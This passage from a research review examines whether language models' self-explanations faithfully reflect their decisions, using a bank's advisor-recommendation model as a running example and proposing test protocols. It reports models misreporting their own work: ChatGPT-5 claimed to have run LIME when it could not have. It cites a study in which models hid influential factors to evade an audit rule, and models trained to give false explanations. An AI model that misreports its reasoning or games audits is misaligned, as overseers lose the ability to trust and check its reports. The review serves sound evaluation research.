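The other problem is that a model's F1 score falls to zero if it stops declaring matches whenever a record has gaps, even if it ranked the fields badly. Removing fields in random order would show how much of the drop comes from the gaps alone, but the study doesn't report this baseline.

Under the zero-shot prompt, Claude's area was 0.47 higher, indicating worse explanations, for pairs it had judged wrongly than for pairs it had judged correctly. Worked examples reduced the gap to 0.09. This could mean that Claude's explanations are worst when people most need them. But the measure itself could also contribute to the gap, because removing the field behind a wrong verdict can make the verdict right, which raises the F1 score and counts against a good explanation. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since outside attribution methods showed almost none on the same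 test.

#### Fields and single words

The researchers also had the models score single words, ranked the fields by their average word score, and compared this ranking with the models' direct ranking of the fields. The two rankings barely agreed, with tau at 0.2 or lower in 84 of the 90 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

Averaging may cause some of this. Suppose a product title has ten words and only the model number matters. If that word scores 0.9 and the rest score 0, the title averages 0.09 and ranks below a one-word price field that scores 0.2. A model's scores could be sensible at both levels and still seem inconsistent. But CERTA, one of the outside methods in the study, reached average taus of 0.15 to 0.35 under the same averaging, so the models' own scores seem less coherent.

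#### How the models said they calculated the scores

Teofili and colleagues also asked each model, after 20 of its explanations, exactly how it had calculated the scores.

ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME and gave the formulas. It could not have run LIME within a single answer, because LIME requires the model's predictions on many altered inputs. In several cases it wrote that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a simple rule. Llama named various methods, including word similarity, the difference between values, and a default of zero for everything.

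Claude consistently described using a simple rule instead of running the full LIME algorithm. The rule gives positive scores to fields that differ between the records and negative scores to fields that agree, with the size of each score based on general knowledge of the subject. Claude's account is the most believable of the three, but it is also a self-explanation and needs to be tested separately. If it is true, the scores describe which fields should matter when comparing two cameras, and another model could have produced them without any information about Claude's decision.

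### Using self-explanations to guide a search

External explanation methods did much better on the removal test. CERTA finds records that get the opposite verdict, copies their values into the original record and counts how often each field helps reverse the verdict. LEMON is related to LIME.

| Average area, whole fields | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation with worked examples | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
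| LEMON | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid with LEMON | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hybrid with CERTA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Across all prompts, self-explanations averaged 0.15 to 0.32, while both outside methods averaged below 0.1. FakER inflates this gap. Without it, ChatGPT-5 averages 0.09 with worked examples, compared with 0.05 for LEMON. CERTA has an advantage because it chooses fields by altering them, much as the test does. This advantage is fair if the bank wants to know which fields would change a recommendation.

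The drawback of outside methods is the number of queries. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called ELLMER, which uses self-explanations to decide what to test:

1. The model scores the features under all three prompts.
2. ELLMER takes the top half of the fields from each answer, or the top five words.
3. It keeps the features that appear most often across the three answers, again up to half of the fields or five words.
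4. If the scores of these features add up to too little, it includes more features.
5. CERTA or another outside method then tests only the features that remain.

This would leave nine of the bank's 18 fields. Testing them one at a time would need half as many altered records. The reduction is much larger for combinations, because nine fields that can each be changed or left alone have 512 combinations, while 18 have 262,144. The study's abstract reports a reduction of up to tenfold, while its results section reports tenfold to a hundredfold.

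The hybrid was nearly as faithful as the outside methods, so the top halves of the models' rankings usually contained the fields that mattered, even if their exact order was poor. But the hybrid can't find an influence that the model never mentions. If the explanations from all three prompts left out the men's wealth in Matton and colleagues' bake-sale question, as GPT-4o's explanations did, ELLMER would never test it. The bank could reduce this risk by also testing a few uncited fields chosen at random and any it has particular reason to worry about, such as marital status.

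### Asking for a rationale first

The rationale-guided prompt in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* made edits more plausible, but its cost in faithfulness varied between models. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence implies another. Each model had to edit a text just enough to reverse its own verdict, under one of three prompts:

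- **Baseline:** a new session in which the prompt stated the original verdict and asked for the edit.
- **Chat history:** the same request, made in the conversation where the model had given its verdict.
- **Rationale first:** the model listed the words behind the verdict, such as "dull" and "predictable", and could then change only those words.

The table shows the published results averaged over both tasks. "Human evidence" is the share of a model's edits that changed words human annotators had marked as evidence.

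| | Baseline | Chat history | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed, all ten models | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Verdict reversed, Qwen models of 14B and above | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Human evidence, all ten models | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Human evidence, Qwen models of 14B and above | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Over all ten models, asking for a rationale first lowered faithfulness only in comparison with the chat-history prompt, so Kalyvas and colleagues' general conclusion is too strong. The larger Qwen models do show the trade-off clearly, since their edits reversed the verdict less often when the prompt asked for a rationale first than under either of the other prompts.

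The rule about which words the model could change may explain much of this. If "failed to engage" also made the review negative but the model left it off its list, the model could not change that phrase in its edit. A tester could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of making a list by asking for the list but letting the model change any part of the review.

### Irrelevant context

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether irrelevant wording changes what models report about themselves. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they described their state in a few words and rated their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and strain, though it had no effect on the task.

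After a model used the relief tool, its next strain rating was 1.17 points lower on average. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on all four models, and none on Opus. The relief tool's description was enough to lower the rating even when the tool's reply was neutral. Telling the models to ignore such language did not remove the effect for Gemini or Grok, while Opus stopped using the tool.

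The free-text descriptions barely changed. The share that were positive rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, which could be chance. Szeider sorted the words into only three groups, so a move from "stuck" to "frustrated" would not count as a change, and the result doesn't show that words are more robust to rewording than numbers.

The models were reporting states rather than reasons for a decision, so the result applies only indirectly to the bank. A shift in the rating may also be faithful. Szeider compares the tool to a placebo because its description might have changed something inside the model, in which case the lower rating was accurate.

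The bank can avoid this ambiguity by adding the irrelevant text only after the model has recommended an advisor. For example, the employee could ask for the reasons and mention that the retirement planning team will read them. If "retirement plan importance" then appears among the reasons more often than it does in repeats without the remark, the wording has changed the explanation but not the decision, which the model had already made.

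### When the format changes the decision

The bank also needs to know whether asking for an explanation changes the recommendation itself. Most of the evidence comes from studies of output formats such as JSON.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that strict formats significantly reduced models' ability to reason but could improve classification. In their tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a medical diagnosis dataset in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited its possible answers. Kurt disputed the results in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 on the blog of .txt, which sells software for structured output.

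Later studies separate the effect of requesting a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with software that blocks every token that would break the rules. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that the request caused most of the harm in six open-weight models. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 points. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the 25.3-point loss comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

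Requesting a format affects newer commercial models less. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss with Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. However, *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that a JSON template cut Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard maths problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. The template required the model to write its whole solution, with checks, inside the fields, and Haiku often ran out of tokens. It scored 80.7% when given an equally detailed request for prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. A strong model that has to return an advisor and three field names is therefore unlikely to lose much accuracy.

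A bank's model could change its recommendations when it answers in a structured format instead of free text. The open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested gave wrong answers in a structured format to about a quarter of the questions they answered correctly in free text. Average accuracy fell by only a few points, because other answers changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes would have happened even if the same prompt had been repeated. The bank has no answer key for its recommendations, so it has to detect such changes by comparing the recommendations from the two formats.

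The form of the question can also change the model's answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a 7B Qwen model had to state which of two events caused the other. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, it scored 0.263 when it had to answer yes or no and 0.988 when it chose between options A and B. An employee who asks "Is Advisor 7 the best match?" might likewise get a different decision from one who asks the model to choose among all 13 advisors.

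#### Reasons before or after the decision

A language model generates its answer from beginning to end, so the earlier parts can influence the later ones. Pawar and colleagues' monitoring prompt put the decision before the reasons, and Teofili and colleagues' zero-shot prompt put the verdict before the scores. In that order, the written reasons can't affect the decision. If the reasons come first, they become part of the input for the decision.

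Models that need to work through a problem do better if they can write before they answer. When Fan made GPT-4o-mini submit its answer through a function call, the model wrote no reasoning first and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When models could reason freely and convert the result to JSON afterwards, Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by reformatting a free answer in a separate step. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this within one answer by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then enforcing the format. Small models need this most, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests this is because a rigid format can force their intermediate steps into fields designed for software.

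These studies compare whole solutions, not short lists of reasons, so they are only indirect evidence about the bank's case. Writing three field names gives the model little room to reason, but it could still affect the decision. After writing "age" first, the model might choose an advisor who suits the client's age. The explanation would then be faithful, because it helped produce the decision, but the client might get a different advisor as a result.

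The bank can measure this by testing three prompts on 100 clients: one asks only for a recommendation, one for the recommendation and then the reasons, and one for the reasons first. It should run the recommendation-only prompt twice. Suppose those two runs agree for 95 clients. If the recommendation-then-reasons prompt agrees with the first run for 94, asking for reasons afterwards has had almost no effect. If the reasons-first prompt agrees for only 80, it has probably changed the recommendation for about 15 clients. The bank should then ask for reasons afterwards, unless its live system will write them first. In either case, it should use the same prompt when it edits the clients' records to test those reasons.

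## Comparing free and fixed formats on equal terms

Nobody yet knows whether a fixed feature list makes a model's explanations more or less faithful. Pawar and colleagues found that a fixed list made explanations much more repeatable, but they tested only the fixed-list explanations against the models' decisions. A fair comparison would collect explanations in both formats for the same decisions and test them the same way. No published study seems to have done this.

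Free and fixed formats have to be scored with the same tests because scores from different tests aren't comparable. Doi and colleagues, for example, scored each of their three formats with its own test, and the tests had different maximum scores. Sun also warns against assuming a faithfulness measure that works for one form of explanation will work for another.

### The closest studies

Hong and Roth came closest to comparing free and fixed formats on equal terms. In their work on passages, one model predicted another's answers to new questions. They tried both the answering models' own explanations and short lists of influential text inserted into a fixed template.

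| What the predictor read | Gain in exactly correct predictions, three models |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 points |
| The selected evidence, rewritten as a fluent sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| The model's own justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
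| The model's own chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 points |

The template sentences beat the models' justifications, but they weren't self-explanations, because an outside attribution method had selected them. The result may only show that this method captured more information about the models than self-explanations could. Still, the rewritten version is a useful warning, because it started from the same kind of evidence and lost most of the benefit. Giving the predictor more reasons also helped, raising the average gain from 13.8 points with one sentence to 16.9 with three.

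*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared two fixed formats but did not test free text. Models chose between two options, such as drugs described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers fitted a regression to each model's earlier choices and used it to infer which attribute drove each new one. The attribute a model named along with its choice matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time. When the model scored all four attributes in a fresh session, the top-scoring attribute matched 61.3% of the time. Scoring matched more often for drugs (63.3% against 57.4%) and slightly less often for public policies (66.7% against 69.7%), so one format's advantage may not carry over to another subject.

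*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* compared two formats for the same decisions. It calculated what share of a model's total feature score fell on the fields that the model changed in its edited record. This measures how much the two formats agree, but they could agree on the wrong fields.

### A protocol for the bank

The bank could make the missing comparison with 100 clients:

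1. Ask the model for a recommendation and nothing else, and record it.
2. Continue the conversation by asking for exactly three reasons in the model's own words, before it has seen the feature list.
3. Return to the recorded recommendation and, in a separate call, ask for exactly three names from the list.
4. In both calls, ask the model to repeat its recommendation after the reasons, and check that it hasn't changed.
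5. Have two coders match each free reason to one field, several fields or none, without seeing any test results.
6. Report how often the coders agreed and what share of the reasons were off-list.
7. Apply the same interventions to three reasons from each format.

The model gives its recommendation before it is asked for reasons, because the request can change the recommendation. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models choices between risky options. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to those of a perfectly rational agent, while asking for a full mathematical explanation often moved them back. Either request made Claude Haiku 4.5's choices less rational.

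The separate calls keep each format from influencing the other. If the list came first, the model might repeat the listed names in its free answer. If the free answer came first, the model might translate it into field names, and the two formats would look more alike than they are.

Some recommendations will probably change anyway. Suppose the model keeps its recommendation for 96 clients in the free format and 91 with the list. The bank should compare the formats only on clients whose recommendation stayed the same in both, and report how many it excluded. Otherwise one format might look better because the difficult cases dropped out of its sample.

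For the last step, the bank should test all 18 fields for every client before anyone reads the explanations. It can then score both formats from the same table. This takes more tests than checking only the cited fields, but it shows what the explanations in each format left out.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, give another reason to choose the tests in advance. They prove that if testers mostly check the factors a model calls important, the model can avoid penalties by calling nothing important. In an experiment that spelled out the payoffs, commercial models almost always hid factors under one testing rule and reported them truthfully under another. The bank's model may have no such incentive, but a vague free-text answer would still escape testing if the bank tested only the reasons it could easily match to a field.

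### Matching free reasons to fields

Suppose the 100 clients produce 300 free reasons. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Coders' final decision | Example | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One field | "She runs her own firm" | 240 |
| Several fields | "Most of her wealth is in the firm" | 30 |
| No field | "She seems uneasy about risk" | 30 |

The off-list rate is therefore 30/300, or 10%. The coders must not know which fields changed the recommendation, because that could influence how they read an ambiguous reason. "She will want to stop working within a few years" could mean age or financial goals, and a coder who knew that only age had changed the recommendation might choose age. The coders also shouldn't see the model's list choices for the same client.

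Suppose the coders initially agree on which of the three rows a reason belongs in for 255 of the 300 reasons, or 85%. If each coder put 80% of reasons in the first row and 10% in each of the others, they would agree on 66% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.66) ÷ 0.34 = 0.56

The coders achieved only a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The bank should also report agreement on the specific field, and the coders should settle their differences before they see any test results. A language model could do the coding more cheaply. Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o in a similar way, to judge which concepts the explanations cited. The coding model should be different from the one under test, and a person should check a sample of its coding.

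#### What happens to the off-list reasons

Now suppose the bank counts a reason as confirmed if changing the field, or group of fields, it refers to changes the recommendation clearly more often than repeating the query unchanged does.

| Kind of reason | Confirmed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, one field | 144 | 240 | 60% |
| Free, several fields | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| Free, no field | Not tested | 30 | |
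| From the fixed list | 165 | 300 | 55% |

If the bank drops every reason that doesn't match exactly one field, the free format scores 60% and the fixed format 55%. If it counts all 300 reasons, the free format has 156 confirmed and 30 unknown. Its true share is between 52% and 62%, so either format could be better.

The bank can narrow this range by designing edits to test some of the off-list reasons. Suppose 12 of them concern the advisors' experience, and changing the advisors' records confirms five of those reasons. The other 18 are too vague to test, such as "a good overall fit". The free format's range is then 54% to 60%. A reader who needs to check the explanations can reasonably count the vague reasons as failures, which puts the free format at 54%, almost level with the fixed format.

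Dropping reasons also makes the remaining ones look better, because a model's later reasons tend to be weaker, as they were in Pawar and colleagues' advisor task. If a model usually puts its off-list reason last, dropping that reason raises the free format's average even if the model is no better at identifying what drove its decision. The fixed format's average doesn't get this boost, because every name on the list counts toward it.

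Changing two fields will usually affect the recommendation more than changing one, even if the model gave a poor reason. The bank should therefore compare any reason that covers several fields with randomly chosen groups of the same number of fields.

### Separating changes of wording from changes of reason

The same coding can show how much of the fall in positional instability that Pawar and colleagues reported, from 0.929 to 0.235, came from wording. The bank would collect a second set of free reasons for the same clients, have the coders match them to fields too, and count the positions where the reason itself had changed.

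Suppose 120 of the 300 positions still differ after coding, which gives an instability of 0.40. This middle figure is invented, but the other two are Pawar and colleagues' results for the advisor task.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.929 − 0.40 | 0.529 | 76% |
| Changes of reason that the fixed list prevents | 0.40 − 0.235 | 0.165 | 24% |

On these numbers, about three-quarters of the improvement comes from the list preventing paraphrase. The remaining quarter is a real difference in which reasons the model gives or how it ranks them. The list may help the model settle on its true reasons, or it may lead the model to repeat the same safe choices, so the bank would still need the intervention results to tell which.

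Excluding positions with off-list reasons can make the free format look more stable than it is. Suppose 48 positions contain an off-list reason in at least one of the two runs, and 42 of them changed. Of the other 252 positions, 78 changed, so excluding the 48 lowers instability from 0.40 to 0.31, and wording then seems to explain 89% of the gap instead of 76%. Giving all off-list reasons a single "none" code would also be misleading, because a change from "uneasy about risk" to "the advisor's experience" would count as no change.

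Coders can also record the kind of change. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), which changed the pronouns in medical cases, distinguishes between changes in the factor a model treats as decisive, in the order of its reasoning, and in its tone. For the bank, only the tone changes if "probably near retirement" becomes "clearly near retirement", but the model has given a new reason if it cites education instead of age.

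### Two checks that need no coding

#### Predicting other recommendations

The bank could measure the simulatability gain for both formats by giving a predictor either the free reasons or the three field names, without anyone having to decide which field a free reason refers to.

Prose has an advantage here because it can state a direction or threshold. That makes it more useful, but it doesn't show that the model knows more about its own decision when it writes prose. To measure that, the bank can borrow the control that Mayne and colleagues used and swap in explanations from another model that made the same recommendation. Here are some invented results:

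| Normalised gain | Free reasons | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own explanation | 34% | 20% |
| Another model's explanation in the same format | 31% | 15% |
| Advantage of the model's own explanation | 3 points | 5 points |

In this case, the bank should give its employees the prose, although the fixed list contains more information that only the model could supply.

The predictor's answers may also not depend on the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how classifiers would label texts. The classifiers had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. Given only a description of the task and the label names, predictors scored over 70% on several datasets, so they had evidently predicted many of the classifiers' mistakes without any information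 about the classifiers. Explanations usually added little, and the clearest gains came on a difficult task with easily confused emotions.

A small difference between the bank's formats could therefore mean that the predictor relied on its own view of who suits Advisor 7. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases a model gets wrong and using several predictors. The bank has no correct answers with which to identify such cases, but it can include more clients for whom its model disagrees with other models. It should also include a baseline that restates the recommendation without a reason, to test whether the predictor responds to the reasons or only to the restated recommendation.

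#### Models that follow a known rule

If researchers train a model to follow a rule they chose, they can compare the reasons it gives with that rule. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. Each copy learned to answer yes or no from ten named fields in one of three settings: buying a car, choosing a film, or deciding whether to break a safety policy. Its rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. For example, a rule might require a yes if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

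The researchers trained a third of the copies to add true explanations, a third to add false ones that cited only irrelevant fields, and a third to give no explanation. They then showed GPT-5.1 ten of a copy's decisions and asked it to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. In one version of the test, GPT-5.1 also saw the copy's explanations, which the researchers got by starting the copy's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because".

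The table shows how often the predictions matched the copy's decisions. It also gives an F1 score for the fields in the inferred rule. This score is high only if the rule includes most of the true fields and few others.

| Training included | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Field F1 without | Field F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True explanations | 73.0% | 81.8% | 60.1% | 80.5% |
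| No explanations | 75.0% | 76.4% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| False explanations | 75.0% | 73.1% | 64.2% | 56.2% |

True explanations helped a lot, but almost a fifth of the predictions made with them were still wrong. Each explanation covered only the branch of the rule that applied to one case, and the researchers cut it off after ten tokens, probably too early to finish a rule with three or four conditions. False explanations lowered accuracy by two points, which could be chance, but GPT-5.1 included the fields they cited more often than random selection would (21.8% against 15.2%).

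*Pando* varies whether an explanation is true rather than its format, but a researcher could use its models to compare formats. The models trained without explanations are the most suitable, because the others have learned to answer in one style. The researcher could ask each model for a free-form explanation and for a selection from the ten field names, then see which led to better predictions. They could also compare the selected fields with those in the rule, including any that matter only in combination.

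In the middle row, though, asking these copies for reasons raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error, so they may have too little self-knowledge for either format to reveal. The GPT-4o models that Plunkett and colleagues trained on invented shoppers might be a better choice, since they could partly report their preferences without being trained to explain them.

### Can random variation explain the results?

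Herrewijnen and colleagues object that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for language models. If the bank changes a client's age and the model recommends a different advisor, the recommendation might have changed even without the edit. The change might also be due to a trivial feature of the edited text, since spacing, capital letters or an added "Please answer this question" can affect a model's output. Their paper is an opinion piece with no experiment, but both effects are real. They conclude that testers should not treat a single run as definitive and should measure sensitivity to the prompt separately.

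The bank can do both. It first queries the unchanged record many times to find out how often the recommendation changes by itself. It then does the same with versions that state the same facts differently, for example with the fields in another order. Here are invented results for the client with the printing firm:

| Record | Recommendations other than Advisor 7 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 of 30 | 20% |
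| Same facts, presented differently | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Education changed | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Age changed | 21 of 30 | 70% |

Changing the client's age raises the flip rate by 50 percentage points over the unchanged record, with a 95% margin of error of about 22 points, so random variation can't plausibly explain the increase. The rate is also 40 points higher than for the reworded records, so sensitivity to presentation isn't a good explanation either. Education shows no clear effect, but without the two controls, the bank might have concluded that it changed the recommendation in about a quarter of cases.

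With only a few trials, a field with no influence can appear to have some. If the recommendation changes by itself 20% of the time, it will change at least once in three trials 49% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the variance of a measured flip rate as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent trials. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 29 points with three trials and 9 points with 30.

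The bank also has to choose its reference recommendation carefully, because if it used one of the model's less common recommendations, even the unchanged record would have a high flip rate. It can avoid this by using the most common recommendation from a first batch of queries as the reference and measuring flips in a second batch.

Pawar and colleagues don't report a flip rate for unchanged inputs. That rate may be close to zero at temperature 0, but outputs could still be sensitive to wording. Judging by their trials with similar passages, a bit under half of the apparent effect of the first-cited risk could come from the particular passage rather than the category of risk.

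Random variation is less of a problem when comparing formats, because both are scored on the same tests. Suppose the free reasons average 0.50 on necessity, the listed ones average 0.45, and the recommendation changes by itself 20% of the time. Subtracting 0.20 from both scores leaves the gap at 0.05. The noise makes a small gap harder to detect, but it doesn't favour either format.

The controls don't answer the rest of Herrewijnen and colleagues' objection, which is that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. They point to models that still assign a sentiment to a text stripped of every word that expressed one. They accept that this can be evidence against an explanation that cited those words. But the bank's model might infer a missing age from the client's wish for a retirement income. Age would then look irrelevant, and repeating the unchanged query would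 not reveal the mistake.

The controls also can't show whether the model is reacting to an odd combination that an edit created, such as a young client who wants a retirement income. The bank could avoid this by comparing pairs of similar real clients, if it has enough of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that text written by a language model may contain patterns that another model responds to. The bank can reduce that risk by using fixed templates for its edits, but testing free reasons such as "uneasy about risk" often requires newly written text, so the problem affects the free format more.
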